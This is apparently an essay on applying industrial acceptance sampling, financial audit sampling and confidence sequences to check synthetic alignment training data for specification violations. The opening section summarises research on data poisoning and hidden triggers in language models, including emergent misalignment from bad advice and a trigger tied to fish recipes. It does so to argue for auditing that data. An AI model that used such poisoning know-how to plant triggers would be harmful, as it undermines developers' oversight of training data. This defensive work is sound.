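A plausible reason for the difference is that the trigger never appears in the clean data, so no clean example contradicts the planted ones. Accidental violations usually occur alongside similar examples that are correct. In the dosing clause, there are nine correct responses for every wrong one. This might also help explain why bad health advice had no visible effect until it reached a sizeable share, since the same data included correct advice on the same subject. If so, the absolute number matters most for violations that have a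 common cue. For the rest, the proportion of violations among similar examples matters more than the proportion across the whole corpus or the absolute number. But this is an inference from experiments that differ in many other ways.

The evidence on ordinary mistakes is thin. When Wang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned models on text written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the model had also become slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned to begin with. This supports the objection. But they also found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than blatantly wrong advice, so a violation that looks like an honest mistake can still be harmful.

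Accidental violations can also share a cue more easily in synthetic data. In X-Coder, one mechanical fault caused nearly all the incorrect test labels. If all 400 dosing violations came from one template in which the user is a school nurse, mentioning a school nurse could become a trigger. Even an ordinary subject can act as a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were harmful, and all the harmful recipes were for fish. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip, but never to one bored on a road trip. Developers of synthetic corpora therefore have less reason than other developers to assume that accidental violations will have little effect.

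### The cost of ruling out a fixed number

Nobody has shown that 250 violations is a safe limit for alignment data, but the figure is useful for estimating how much review such a limit would require. In the invented corpus, 250 violations are 0.0125% of the examples. To rule out that many at 95% confidence, reviewers would have to read about 23,800 examples and find no violations. If the corpus contained the 400 dosing violations, a sample of that size would have a 99% chance of including at least one.

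| Corpus size | 250 violations as a rate | Clean examples needed to rule out 250 | Reading time at two minutes each | Clean examples needed to rule out a rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.125% | 2,380 | 80 hours | 2,970 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.0125% | 23,800 | 790 hours | 2,990 |
| 20,000,000 | 0.00125% | 238,000 | 7,900 hours | 2,990 |

If a corpus grows tenfold and the sample size stays the same, the bound on the violation rate doesn't change, but the bound on the number of violations becomes ten times looser. The sample size needed also depends heavily on how many violations it takes to change the model's behaviour. If it takes 750, a sample of about 8,000 examples with no violations is enough for the corpus of 2,000,000.

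The calculation changes if only violations of the same clause add up. Ruling out 250 violations among the 4,000 dosing examples takes 47 clean examples, and ruling out the same number for a clause of average size takes about 475. Checking all 50 clauses this way would still take about 23,800, so the developer can reduce the reading only by being stricter about some clauses than others.

### Different rates for different clauses

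A dosing violation could lead to an injury, while a response that ignores a rule about length wastes a little of the reader's time. It makes sense to tolerate fewer violations of the first kind. The developer of the invented corpus might sort the clauses like this:

| Likely result of a violation | Clauses | Tolerable rate | Clean examples per clause | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious physical harm | 5 | 0.1% | 2,995 | 14,975 |
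| A misled user or a loss of privacy | 15 | 1% | 299 | 4,485 |
| A less useful answer | 30 | 3% | 99 | 2,970 |

The total is 22,430 examples, or about 750 hours of reading. Applying the strictest rate to every clause would take about 5,000 hours. Small clauses need somewhat less reading than the table shows.

The rates in the table are judgements about harm, and no experiment supports these particular figures. Some evidence suggests that clauses also differ in how easily a model learns to break them from bad data. Chen and colleagues found that some kinds of misbehaviour emerge far more readily than others, but the kind of misbehaviour alone explained only about 8% of the variation in their training results. Differences between datasets explained a further 33%.

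Sorting by severity is also unreliable because violations of a clause can affect behaviour far beyond what that clause governs, as emergent misalignment shows. After Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance, it suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Chen and colleagues found that a dataset that induced one kind of misbehaviour usually induced many. A developer should therefore be reluctant to set a very high tolerable rate even for a clause that seems minor, particularly if its violations involve bad advice rather than poor formatting.

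A developer who wants firmer grounds for a limit could run a dose-response experiment by adding known numbers of violations of one clause to the corpus, training a model on each version and testing it with prompts that resemble the violations. The tolerable rate should then be well below the lowest dose that changes the model's behaviour. This threshold may not carry over to another model. Qwen3-8B began answering in German after about 500 bad examples, while a smaller Gemma model did so only after a few thousand. If larger models are generally more susceptible, as they were in the experiments by Hu and colleagues, a limit based on tests of a small model would be too high for a larger one.

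## Accept-or-reject plans from industrial inspection

After finding an upper bound on violations, the developer still has to decide whether to train on the corpus. In acceptance sampling, the developer sets a rule for this decision before anyone reads an example. The rule specifies how many examples to read and how many violations among them are enough to reject the lot, which is the set of examples accepted or rejected as a whole.

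Harold Dodge, an engineer at AT&T's manufacturing arm, began developing such rules in the 1920s. According to *Introduction Historical Background*, a textbook chapter, he and Harry Romig had a set of tables by 1927 and published them in 1941. The US military needed the method because testing a bullet destroys it, and, as NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* points out, testing every bullet would have left none to ship. Dodge and Romig's wartime tables led to the military standard MIL-STD-105. The Department of Defense cancelled that standard in 1995, according to *Brief History of ANSI/ASQ Z1.4* (Vandenbemden, 2024). Factories now use its civilian successors, the American standard ANSI/ASQ Z1.4 and the international ISO 2859-1.

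### Sample size, acceptance number and the two risks

A plan consists of a sample size n and an acceptance number c, the most violations the sample can contain for the developer to accept the lot. Because the sample may not resemble the lot, the plan will sometimes reject a good lot (the producer's risk) or accept a bad one (the consumer's risk). The developer defines "good" and "bad" by choosing a violation rate for each, then sets the two risks. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, another textbook chapter, gives 5% and 10% as the customary risks.

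Suppose the developer of the invented corpus wants to accept a lot with a violation rate of 0.01% at least 95% of the time, and a lot with a rate of 0.1% at most 10% of the time. In 2,000,000 examples, those rates are 200 and 2,000 violations. The chance of acceptance is the chance that the sample contains c violations or fewer. With m = np, the Poisson approximation gives

P(accept) = e⁻ᵐ (1 + m + m²/2! + … + mᶜ/c!)

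To find a plan, the developer starts with c = 0, finds the smallest sample size at which the bad lot passes at most 10% of the time, and checks whether the good lot passes often enough. If it doesn't, the developer raises c by one and tries again.

| True violation rate | Accepted with c = 0, n = 2,302 | Accepted with c = 1, n = 3,890 | Accepted with c = 2, n = 5,320 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 89% | 98% | 99.7% |
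| 0.01% | 79% | 94% | 98% |
| 0.02% | 63% | 82% | 91% |
| 0.05% | 32% | 42% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.2% | 1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Plotting one of these columns against the true rate gives the plan's operating characteristic curve. An ideal curve would drop straight from 100% to 0% at the tolerable rate. Larger samples make the drop steeper, but making it vertical requires reading the entire lot.

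The plan with c = 2 is the first to meet both requirements, and it takes about 177 hours of reading at two minutes per example. The plan with c = 1 takes 48 fewer hours but narrowly misses one requirement, because it accepts a good lot 94% of the time. The 5% figure is only a convention, so many developers would reasonably choose c = 1.

The plan gives no guarantee for lots with violation rates between the two chosen rates. A lot at 0.05% passes the c = 2 plan half the time. The invented corpus, whose 400 dosing violations put it at 0.02%, would pass 91% of the time even though a tenth of its dosing examples are wrong. Acceptance is also slightly weaker evidence than the 95% bounds in earlier sections, because this plan allows a 10% risk of accepting a bad lot. To ensure that any accepted lot has a 95% upper bound of 0.1% or less, the developer would have to read about 6,300 examples.

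### Accepting only clean samples

The c = 0 plan needs less than half as much reading. It is also easy to defend in public, since the developer never has to explain why it found two violations and trained on the data anyway. But the plan rejects about a fifth of good lots. It accepts lots 95% of the time only when their true violation rate is about 0.002% or lower, which is 45 violations in 2,000,000. *When and How to Use Zero Acceptance Number Sampling* (Levinson, 2018) therefore recommends such plans to suppliers who are extremely confident in their quality.

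*Acceptance Sampling*, an older textbook chapter, attributes many c = 0 plans to "the illusion that if the sample is perfect, the lot will be perfect". It connects them with another mistake, sampling a fixed percentage of every lot. If inspectors check a tenth of each lot and accept the lot only when the sample has no defects, a lot that is 4% defective passes 81% of the time if it has 50 items, but less than 2% of the time if it has 1,000. The protection depends almost entirely on the number of items in the sample, as it does with an upper bound.

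*MultiWorldBench* (2026), whose annotators judge videos, still inspects a fixed 20% of the annotations in each batch. If more than 10% of the inspected annotations are wrong, a different annotator redoes the batch. If a fifth of all the annotations in a batch are wrong, a batch of 50 would pass about 35% of the time, and a batch of 500 less than 1% of the time.

The published industrial tables avoid this mistake, but they don't suit a training corpus well either. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) covers acceptable defect rates of 0.01% and above and warns against using its plans for parts-per-million rates. The plans are also designed around the defect rate at which lots should usually pass, so a single plan may protect the buyer poorly. For an acceptable rate of 0.1%, the smallest sample is 125 items with no defects allowed,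 and a lot with ten times that rate would pass 28% of the time.

The standard makes up for this over a long series of lots. Inspectors move to a stricter plan if they reject two of any five consecutive lots, and if they reject five lots under the stricter plan, they stop accepting lots until the supplier fixes the cause. A developer who generates one corpus and trains on it has no such series. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Sampling a Stream of Product by Attributes* (2008), which preserves the military tables, advises anyone with an isolated lot to choose a plan based on the bad rate and its risk, as in the calculation above.

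### Reading in stages

A very good or very bad lot often shows itself early, and a plan can take advantage of this. In double sampling, reviewers read a first sample and go on to a second only if the result is unclear. For the same two rates, the developer could use this plan:

1. Read 2,920 examples. Accept the lot if they contain no violations, and reject it if they contain three or more.
2. If they contain one or two, read another 2,920. Accept the lot if the two samples together contain no more than two violations.

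Like the single sample of 5,320 examples, this plan accepts good lots 98% of the time and bad lots 10% of the time. Reviewers read an average of 3,650 examples for a good lot, which saves about 55 hours compared with the single sample. In the worst case, they read 5,840.

During the Second World War, Abraham Wald extended the idea with the sequential probability ratio test, in which the reviewer can stop after any example. The test tracks the probability of the results so far in a bad lot divided by their probability in a good one. If the violation rate is 0.1% in a bad lot and 0.01% in a good one, each violation multiplies this ratio by ten, and each acceptable example multiplies it by about 0.9991. The developer rejects the lot when the ratio reaches 18, which is (1 − 0.10)/0.05, and accepts it when the ratio falls to 0.105, which is 0.10/(1 − 0.05).

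In practice the reviewer needs only a short list of limits. The lot passes after about 2,500 examples if the reviewer has found no violations. Each violation found raises that limit by about 2,560, so a lot with one passes at about 5,060. The lot fails if the second violation turns up within the first 1,900 examples or the third within the first 4,460. A good lot takes about 3,200 examples on average. The developer has to shuffle the lot once and have reviewers read it in that order, keeping a shared count of violations if there are several reviewers.

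Wald's test permits stopping at any time because its limits account for repeated looks at the data. The limits of an ordinary plan don't, so each extension of the sample, such as reading on from 2,995 examples to 4,740 in the earlier example, raises the risk of accepting a bad lot. The plans with c = 0 to c = 4 each accept a lot with a 0.1% violation rate only 10% of the time, but a developer who tries them in turn and accepts the lot as soon as one is satisfied will accept it about 22% of the time.

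Tao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?*, apply a modern relative of Wald's test to synthetic data. They imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets, one result after another, that the synthetic data improves a trained model. If it doesn't, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever holding 20 units. The developer can therefore check the total after every result and stop testing when it reaches 20. The test measures whether a dataset is useful, so a corpus could pass it and still contain many violations. The same mathematics yields upper bounds that remain valid at every sample size, and some financial auditors use them.

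### Trials on annotated text

Klie and colleagues believe they were the first to apply acceptance sampling to data annotation. They consider batches of 1,000 annotations under two settings. In the strict setting, a batch with 1% errors should pass at least 99% of the time, and a batch with 3% errors at most 10% of the time. In the relaxed setting, a batch with 2% errors should pass at least 95% of the time, and a batch with 5% errors at most 20% of the time. Under the strict single-sample plan, a reviewer reads 428 of the 1,000 annotations and accepts the batch if at most eight contain errors.

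They then simulated the plans on two datasets whose errors other researchers had already counted, with 1,000 repetitions each. In CoNLL 2003, which marks names in news text, 6.42% of the 3,380 sentences contained an error. In IMDB, which labels film reviews as positive or negative, 2.01% of 24,799 items were wrong. The table gives the average number of items read.

| Method | CoNLL, strict | CoNLL, relaxed | IMDB, strict | IMDB, relaxed |
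|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 585 | 278 | 682 | 305 |
| Double sample, stopping early | 361 | 185 | 683 | 348 |
| Sequential, no maximum | 92 | 92 | 627 | 620 |
| Sequential, with a maximum | 92 | 98 | 462 | 155 |
| Confidence interval | 803 | 288 | 992 | 260 |

The plans correctly rejected CoNLL almost every time, and sequential sampling needed fewer than 100 sentences to do so. IMDB was harder to judge. Under the strict setting, its error rate falls between the two chosen rates, and the results were inconclusive. Under the relaxed setting, its error rate is almost exactly the good rate, and most methods usually accepted it. The exception was the sequential test with no maximum, which took 620 items on average. Such a test can go through a whole batch without reaching a decision, so Klie and colleagues recommend stopping it once it has checked as many items as the single-sample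 plan would.

The paper's headline result is that sequential acceptance sampling with a maximum needs up to 50% fewer items than estimating the error rate with a confidence interval. In the relaxed IMDB test, however, a confidence interval needed fewer items than a single-sample plan. The comparison also depends on how narrow an interval the user wants. When the interval requires more reading, the user gets an estimate of the error rate in return, whereas a plan gives only an accept-or-reject decision.

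The consumer's risk, which Klie and colleagues call β, is the chance of accepting a batch that is at the bad rate. They could mislead a developer when they write that an accepted batch has an error rate below the good rate "with a chance of β". The chance that an accepted batch is good also depends on how many bad batches the annotators submit.

Their rates of 1% to 5% are far higher than those a developer might want for alignment data, so their sample sizes don't apply. If the developer kept the strict setting but divided both rates by 30, making the bad rate 0.1%, a single sample would need about 17,800 examples and an acceptance number of 12. The plan with c = 2 needs only 5,320, mainly because its bad rate is ten times its good rate, while theirs is only three times.

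Later work on data for language models has borrowed parts of the method. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) analyses an accept-or-reject test for annotators who compare pairs of model answers. If each annotator produces 1,000 comparisons a week, an expert would have to check a few hundred of them per annotator, which the paper describes as infeasible. The number is so high partly because many pairs are nearly tied, so even a careful annotator often disagrees with the expert. An audit of a training corpus would have the same problem with a clause that readers interpret differently.

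*Team, Then Trim* (2026) describes a pipeline that accepts or rejects tables of model-written data batch by batch, but the pipeline judges each batch by how useful it is for training another model. The commercial vendor DataForce also advertises, in *Introducing QC Sampling for AI Training Data Quality*, a service that draws a random sample of annotation tasks and returns a pass or a fail.

### What counts as a lot

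A plan's result applies only to the lot that reviewers sampled, so the developer has to decide where one lot ends and the next begins. Under the military standard, a lot should consist of items of a single type, made "under essentially the same conditions, and at essentially the same time". *MIL-R-48233A(MI)*, a US military specification, is more precise and requires one manufacturer, one unchanged process and the same revision of the drawings.

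For synthetic data, the generating model, prompt template and filter correspond to the manufacturing process, and the specification corresponds to the drawings. A sensible lot therefore comes from one version of the model, one template, one filter setting and one version of the specification. A change to any of them starts a new lot, even if the developer didn't make the change, as when another company silently updates a model it hosts.

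Mixing sources can hide a serious fault. Suppose an old template produced 1,900,000 examples with no violations, and a new one produced 100,000 examples, 1% of which are violations. The combined violation rate is 0.05%, and the c = 2 plan accepts the mixture half the time. If the developer treats the new template's output as a separate lot, the same plan almost never accepts it.

However, each lot needs a full sample, whatever its size. Ten lots would take up to 53,200 examples, or about 1,770 hours. A developer with hundreds of templates can't treat each as a lot, and will have to group templates that share most of their wording or accept a higher tolerable rate for the small ones.

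The military standard also requires the supplier to keep each lot intact. For a corpus, this means freezing the file before drawing the sample, because anything the pipeline adds afterwards had no chance of selection. Reviewers can instead sample during generation. If they reach the rejection limit early, the standard requires them to reject everything made so far, correct the cause and begin a new lot. This suits synthetic data because the developer learns of a broken template before paying for the rest of its output.

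### After a rejection

Suppose reviewers read 5,320 of the 2,000,000 examples, find three violations and reject the lot. Correcting those three barely helps, because at the sample's rate the unread examples contain about 1,100 more.

Factories often inspect every item in a rejected lot and replace the defective ones. If the developer did this under the c = 2 plan, the average violation rate across lots leaving inspection could not exceed about 0.026%, however bad the generator became. A worse generator would have more lots rejected and cleaned. But reading 2,000,000 examples would take about 67,000 hours. Reading the 4,000 dosing examples would take 133 hours, which is feasible.

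For a large lot, the realistic choices are to repair the examples automatically, filter out the bad ones, or change the prompt and regenerate. After any of these, the developer needs a new random sample, because the old one came from a lot that no longer exists. If the developer rechecks the old sample after a repair or filter, it is likely to look clean even if the rest of the lot hasn't improved, because the fix was designed around the violations in that sample. An automatic repair can also introduce new faults. For example, a model that rewrites dosing answers might start asking for the child's weight in conversations about adults.

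Each new sample also gives a bad lot another chance to pass. A lot that stays at 0.1% has a 10% chance of passing the first time, 27% over three attempts and more than 50% over seven. Regenerating the lot with an unchanged prompt carries the same risk, because the underlying rate is the same. The developer can limit the total risk by dividing it in advance, such as 5% for the original lot and 5% for one resubmission. With c = 2, each sample would then need about 6,300 examples. The developer should also require a known cause and a specific fix before any resubmission.

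Filtering also raises the question of how many violations the filter missed. Lawyers face a similar problem when they use software to find relevant documents among millions. Before they stop looking, they read a random sample of the documents the software set aside as irrelevant. The share that turns out to be relevant is called elusion. For a training corpus, the equivalent sample comes from the examples the filter let through.

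Suppose a filter removes 370 of the 400 dosing violations and nothing else. The other 30 make up 0.8% of the 3,630 dosing examples that remain. A random sample of 299 of these has about a 92% chance of including at least one violation, and reading that violation would show the developer what kind of wording the filter misses.

Low elusion alone doesn't show that a filter works. If violations were rare to begin with, a filter that did nothing would leave behind an equally low rate, which would be 0.02% in the whole invented corpus. The developer has to compare the estimated number of violations left behind with the number removed. This requires checking a sample of the removed examples too, since some of them will have been acceptable.

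An elusion test could be added to the pipeline in *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), where a model acting as judge kept 2,871 of 4,413 generated records of agents at work. To check the judge, the researchers drew 100 records from the full set before filtering and found that another model agreed with 91% of its decisions. This measures how much the verdicts depend on the choice of judge. In an elusion test, people would have read a sample of the 2,871 records that went into training and could have caught faults that both models missed.

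### Deming's objection to routine inspection

W. Edwards Deming, the statistician who taught quality control to Japanese industry after World War II, thought manufacturers relied far too much on inspection, and one of his 14 points for managers was to stop depending on it for quality. By the time an inspector finds a defect, the factory has already paid to make the faulty item. The remedy is to improve the process so that defects don't arise.

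He also had a statistical argument. If a process is stable, its lots differ only by chance, so sampling can't separate good lots from bad ones. The chapter *Acceptance Sampling* works through a case in which a factory's product is 4% defective and inspectors accept each lot of 50 items if five sampled items are all sound. They reject 18.5% of the lots, and the lots they accept are still 3.6% defective. Similarly, if a generation pipeline had a steady violation rate of 0.1%, the c = 2 plan would reject nine lots in ten, and the lots it accepted would be just as bad as those it rejected.

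For a stable process, Deming recommended inspecting every item if the defect rate times the cost of a missed defect exceeds the cost of checking one item, and inspecting nothing otherwise. If reading an example costs $1 and 0.01% of examples violate a rule, reading every example is worthwhile only if each missed violation does more than $10,000 of harm.

This rule requires the developer to know the violation rate and that it is stable. The developer of a new pipeline knows neither, and a sample is the cheapest way to find out. Generation pipelines also change more often than most factories do, with each new model or prompt, and the lots before and after a change may have different violation rates. Harm also may not grow in proportion to the number of violations. If a model learns a bad behaviour only after a few hundred examples of it, as in the experiments with planted data, a fixed cost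 per violation can't describe the damage.

Dodge saw inspection as a way to push producers to improve their processes, and NIST quotes him as wanting its severity to vary with the producer's record. Current standards follow this principle. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) adds a procedure that lets some randomly chosen lots skip inspection if the producer's results have been consistently good. A developer could do the same by reading a full sample after every change to the pipeline and much smaller or less frequent samples while nothing changes. When a lot fails, Deming's advice applies, and the developer should work on the prompt that produced the violations before anyone reads another sample.

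## Sampling methods from financial auditing

The inspection plans above give every violation the same weight, even if the model trains on one example once and another twenty times. Financial auditors have methods for records of unequal importance, and their problem is otherwise much like the developer's. A large company may record millions of transactions a year, nearly all of them correct, and checking one can mean tracing it through invoices, contracts and bank statements. The auditor can check only a few but must give an opinion on the accounts as a whole.

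An auditor's opinion offers reasonable assurance that any errors fall below the level of materiality, not that there are none. For each account, auditors set a tolerable misstatement, the largest error the account can contain without making the financial statements materially wrong when combined with errors elsewhere. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing public companies. Under its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, an auditor who samples only part of an account should ordinarily set a lower tolerable misstatement for that part, to leave room for errors in the rest. A developer who audits 40 of the 50 clauses should leave similar room for errors in the other ten.

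### Attribute sampling for tests of controls

Companies protect their accounts with controls, such as a rule that a manager must sign an invoice before anyone pays it. An auditor who plans to rely on a control first tests whether staff follow it. Each payment either has the signature or doesn't, so the auditor can count the unsigned ones as deviations, just as a reviewer counts violations.

Auditors first define a deviation in terms of the company's own rule. *Audit sampling* (1983), a guide from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), gives the example of a rule that staff must stamp each paid invoice "Paid". A paid invoice without the stamp is a deviation, but an unstamped purchase order isn't, because the rule doesn't cover purchase orders. Reviewers of training data also need to define violations in terms of the rule, or they will fail answers that they dislike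 but the rule permits.

The auditor then chooses three numbers. The tolerable deviation rate is the highest rate at which the auditor would still rely on the control as planned. The expected deviation rate is a forecast, often based on last year's audit. The accepted risk is the chance of relying on a control whose true deviation rate exceeds the tolerable rate. The PCAOB mentions 5% to 10% as typical for this risk.

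The first two columns below give AICPA's sample sizes for a tolerable rate of 5% and a risk of 5%. The last two apply the same method to a tolerable rate of 0.1%.

| Expected deviation rate | Items to check | Deviations allowed | Expected violation rate | Examples to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 59 | 0 | 0% | 2,995 |
| 1% | 93 | 1 | 0.02% | 4,740 |
| 2% | 181 | 4 | 0.04% | 9,150 |
| 3% | 361 | 11 | 0.06% | 18,200 |

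The required sample grows quickly as the expected rate approaches the tolerable rate, because the two become harder to distinguish. A developer who expects a violation rate of 0.06% would need about 600 hours of reading to show that the rate is below 0.1%, and might do better to improve the corpus first.

The auditor compares the upper bound with the tolerable rate. In the PCAOB's example, the tolerable rate is 5% and the sample has 60 items. The auditor may accept the control if there are no deviations, but the risk that the true rate exceeds 5% may be too high if there are two or more. The example doesn't cover a single deviation. If the true rate were 5%, a sample of 60 would contain at most one deviation about 19% of the time, so accepting the control with one deviation would exceed even a 10% risk limit.

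*Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) surveyed the sampling experts of six large firms. For tests of controls, most reported confidence levels of 90% to 95%, no expected deviations and a tolerable rate of 5% to 10%. These values imply samples of 22 to 59 items. Two firms let auditors double the sample after finding a deviation and accept the control if they find no more deviations. With a first sample of 22 and a true deviation rate of 10%, this option raises the risk of wrongly accepting the control from about 10% to 12%.

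A developer who copied these numbers could accept 100,000 to 200,000 violations in the invented corpus. Auditors can tolerate such high rates partly because a deviation from a control often does no damage. For example, a payment without a signature may still be correct. In a training corpus, however, the violation is itself the fault the developer is worried about.

Auditors also combine the sample with other evidence. In an appendix to AS 2315, the overall risk of missing a material error is the chance that the error arises multiplied by the chances that the company's controls, the auditor's other tests and the sample each miss it. If an error is certain to arise, controls miss it half the time and other tests miss it 30% of the time, then the sample can miss it 33% of the time and the overall risk is still 5%. This explains why some firms in the survey accept confidence as low as 30% when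 they sample account balances.

The multiplication is valid only if the checks fail independently, but a filter and a reviewer based on similar models may miss the same faults. A developer should therefore have evidence that the automatic checks catch different faults before relying on them to reduce the human sample.

### Monetary unit sampling

To test an amount of money, such as the total that customers owe, auditors often use monetary unit sampling. Among the four firms in the survey that emphasised statistical methods for this purpose, it was the dominant one. Every dollar in the account has the same chance of selection, and the auditor checks the whole record that contains a selected dollar. AICPA describes each dollar as a hook that snags its record. The procedure has four steps:

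1. Divide the tolerable misstatement by 3.00, the factor for no errors at 95% confidence. A tolerable misstatement of $15,000 gives a sampling interval of $5,000, so an account of $500,000 needs 100 selections.
2. Choose a random starting point within the first interval, such as the 2,000th dollar.
3. Add up the records in order and select those that contain the 2,000th dollar, the 7,000th, the 12,000th and so on.
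4. Check each selected record and divide any overstatement by the recorded amount. The result is called the tainting.

A record of $2,500 has a 50% chance of selection, and a record of $5,000 or more is certain to be selected. A fixed interval can produce an unrepresentative sample if the list has a repeating pattern. In the AICPA's example, a payroll lists construction crews of ten with the leader in the same position each time, so taking every tenth name selects either all the leaders or none. A synthetic corpus that lists 50 variations of each seed prompt in a fixed order has the same weakness, so the developer should shuffle it before sampling.

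If a customer's recorded debt is $100 but the true figure is $50, the tainting is 50%. The selected dollar represents an interval of $5,000, so the auditor projects an error of $2,500. To allow for sampling risk, the auditor arranges the taintings from largest to smallest and calculates an upper limit:

U = J × (3.00 + 1.75t₁ + 1.55t₂ + 1.46t₃ + …) + E

J is the sampling interval, t₁ is the largest tainting, and E is the total error in records at least as large as the interval, all of which the auditor has checked. Apart from rounding, the multipliers are the differences between the successive factors given earlier for zero, one, two and three violations. This formula is the Stringer bound, named after the auditor Kenneth Stringer. *A representative sampling plan for auditing health insurance claims* (2007) lists Stringer estimators among the field's standard methods.

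In AICPA's worked example, five small records have taintings of 100%, 75%, 50%, 10% and 5%, and one large record is overstated by $1,000. The actual errors in the sample total $1,426, but the projected error is $13,000 and the upper limit is $35,253. A single nonexistent $50 debt contributes $8,750 of that limit because its tainting is 100%. One expert told Christensen and colleagues that most auditors can't recalculate the projection by hand and don't understand which errors make it large.

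The AICPA warns that the upper limit may be too high once the sample contains errors, so the auditor may reject an acceptable account. The method also works better for overstatements than understatements, because an understated record is less likely to be selected than it should be, and a record of zero cannot be selected.

### Weighting the examples in a training corpus

An example's contribution to training is the equivalent of an amount of money in auditing. In a simple case, this is the example's number of tokens times the number of times the model trains on it, which may be more than once because developers often repeat a small file that they consider important.

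The right sampling weights depend on the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. If the loss covers only the response, tokens in the prompt shouldn't count. If the developer gives one file three times the weight of another in the loss, the sampling weights should do the same. Some training programs average the loss within each example before combining examples. Length then no longer matters, but repetition still does.

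Suppose the developer of the invented corpus repeats the file of 4,000 dosing examples 20 times during training. The model trains once on each of the other 1,996,000 examples, and every example has 500 tokens that count towards the loss.

| Part of the corpus | Share of examples | Share of training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Dosing examples | 0.2% | 3.9% |
| Dosing violations | 0.02% | 0.39% |

The training run covers 1,038 million tokens. If the tolerable rate is 0.1% of tokens, the sampling interval is about 346,000 tokens, which gives 3,000 selections. About 116 of these fall in the dosing file, and about 12 land on violations. A simple random sample of 3,000 examples would include about six from the dosing file and would have a 45% chance of including at least one violation.

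The developer should usually give every violation a tainting of 100%, which treats the whole answer as wrong, rather than score it by the fraction of its text that is wrong. If reviewers find 12 violations and score each at 100%, the upper bound is 0.65% of the training tokens, and the developer rejects the corpus. If they score by the fraction of text instead, and the fault in each answer is one sentence of 25 tokens, the tainting is only 5% and the upper bound falls to 0.13%. That is close to the tolerable rate, even though a tenth of the dosing answers are unsafe.

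Auditors also check that the records add up to the account total, since otherwise they may be sampling from the wrong list. A developer can compare the number of tokens in the sampled file, including repetitions, with the number the training program reports. A mismatch might mean the program loads an older version of the file or skips part of it.

### Confidence sequences and repeated looks

An auditor using either method normally fixes the sample size in advance, because ordinary 95% intervals, like ordinary inspection plans, don't account for stopping as soon as the results look clear.

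Election officials check results with risk-limiting audits, which *RiLACS* (Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas, 2021) explains and extends. Officials draw paper ballots at random and compare them with the announced result. They keep drawing until the evidence for the announced winner is strong enough or they have counted every ballot. If the announced winner actually lost, the chance that they stop before a full count is at most a fixed limit, such as 5%.

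Such an audit can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with one computed after each ballot. At 95% confidence, there is at least a 95% chance that every interval in the series contains the true value. Officials can therefore stop at any point, for any reason. The same property would let a developer read samples until the upper bound on the violation rate falls below the tolerable rate.

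The intervals come from the betting argument that Tao and colleagues used to test whether synthetic data is useful. Here the gambler bets that each example will be acceptable, at odds that would be fair if the violation rate were m. If the gambler stakes a fraction s of their money on each example, an acceptable example multiplies their money by 1 + sm/(1 − m), and a violation multiplies it by 1 − s. As before, the gambler starts with one unit, and the developer can rule out m when the gambler's money reaches 20 units.

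With a tolerable rate of 0.1%, a gambler who stakes everything each time reaches 20 after 2,995 acceptable examples, the same number as in the ordinary calculation. But the gambler loses all the money at the first violation. Staking half each time lets the gambler recover but requires reading more examples.

| Violations found | Sample size if fixed in advance | Sample size if the developer may stop at any time, staking half |
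|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 5,990 |
| 1 | 4,740 | 7,370 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 8,760 |
| 3 | 7,750 | 10,150 |

A developer using the middle column has to choose one row before reading anything. With the right-hand column, the developer can move down a row each time they find a violation, and the total risk stays at 5%. Adjusting the stake to the results so far can reduce the extra reading.

Confidence sequences can require few samples when the answer is clear. Waudby-Smith and colleagues used official results from Canada's 2019 election to simulate an audit of the 63,708 votes cast in the Waterloo district. About 160 ballots were enough to confirm the winner. Bounding the rate of a rare violation requires reading far more examples, because most of them provide very little information about a rate near zero.

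*Test Martingales for bounded random variables* (Hendriks, 2018) developed similar betting-based tests for auditors who build up assurance through repeated random samples. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) extended the election methods to records of unequal value. Sampling continues until the interval for the misstated share of the money is as narrow as the auditor wants. The auditor can change the chances of selection during the audit because the calculation divides each result by the chance of drawing that record.

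The method was tested on simulated accounts in which some transactions were roughly 10 to 1,000 times as large as others. The goal was an interval five percentage points wide at 95% confidence. Drawing transactions in proportion to their value gave narrower intervals than drawing them with equal chances in all four setups, especially when only a few transactions were large. The basic version of equal-chance sampling had to check every transaction to reach the goal. Using a model to predict each transaction's error further reduced the number of checks when the predictions were accurate.

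These simulations favour weighted sampling because the values differed so much and the errors followed a simple pattern. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on four real datasets with known correct labels: 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, two sets of labelled images, and CleanCoNLL, which marks names in news text. The table shows the median number of labels an expert would have to check to estimate the error rate to within two percentage points.

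| Method | Kenya | CIFAR-10N | ReImageNet | CleanCoNLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, guided selection | 603 | 790 | 1,394 | 281 |
| Lin and colleagues, random selection | 814 | 980 | 1,539 | 293 |
| Shekhar and colleagues, random selection with predictions | 2,016 | 2,404 | 2,631 | 233 |
| Shekhar and colleagues, selection by predicted error | Over 5,000 | Over 5,000 | 1,671 | 1,575 |

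The low figure of 233 is a little misleading, because about a quarter of those runs failed to reach the target within 5,000 checks. Lin and colleagues keep most of their improvement when they select at random, so it comes mainly from how they calculate the interval. A precision of two percentage points is far too coarse for a tolerable rate of 0.1%, so none of these sample sizes carries over to alignment data.

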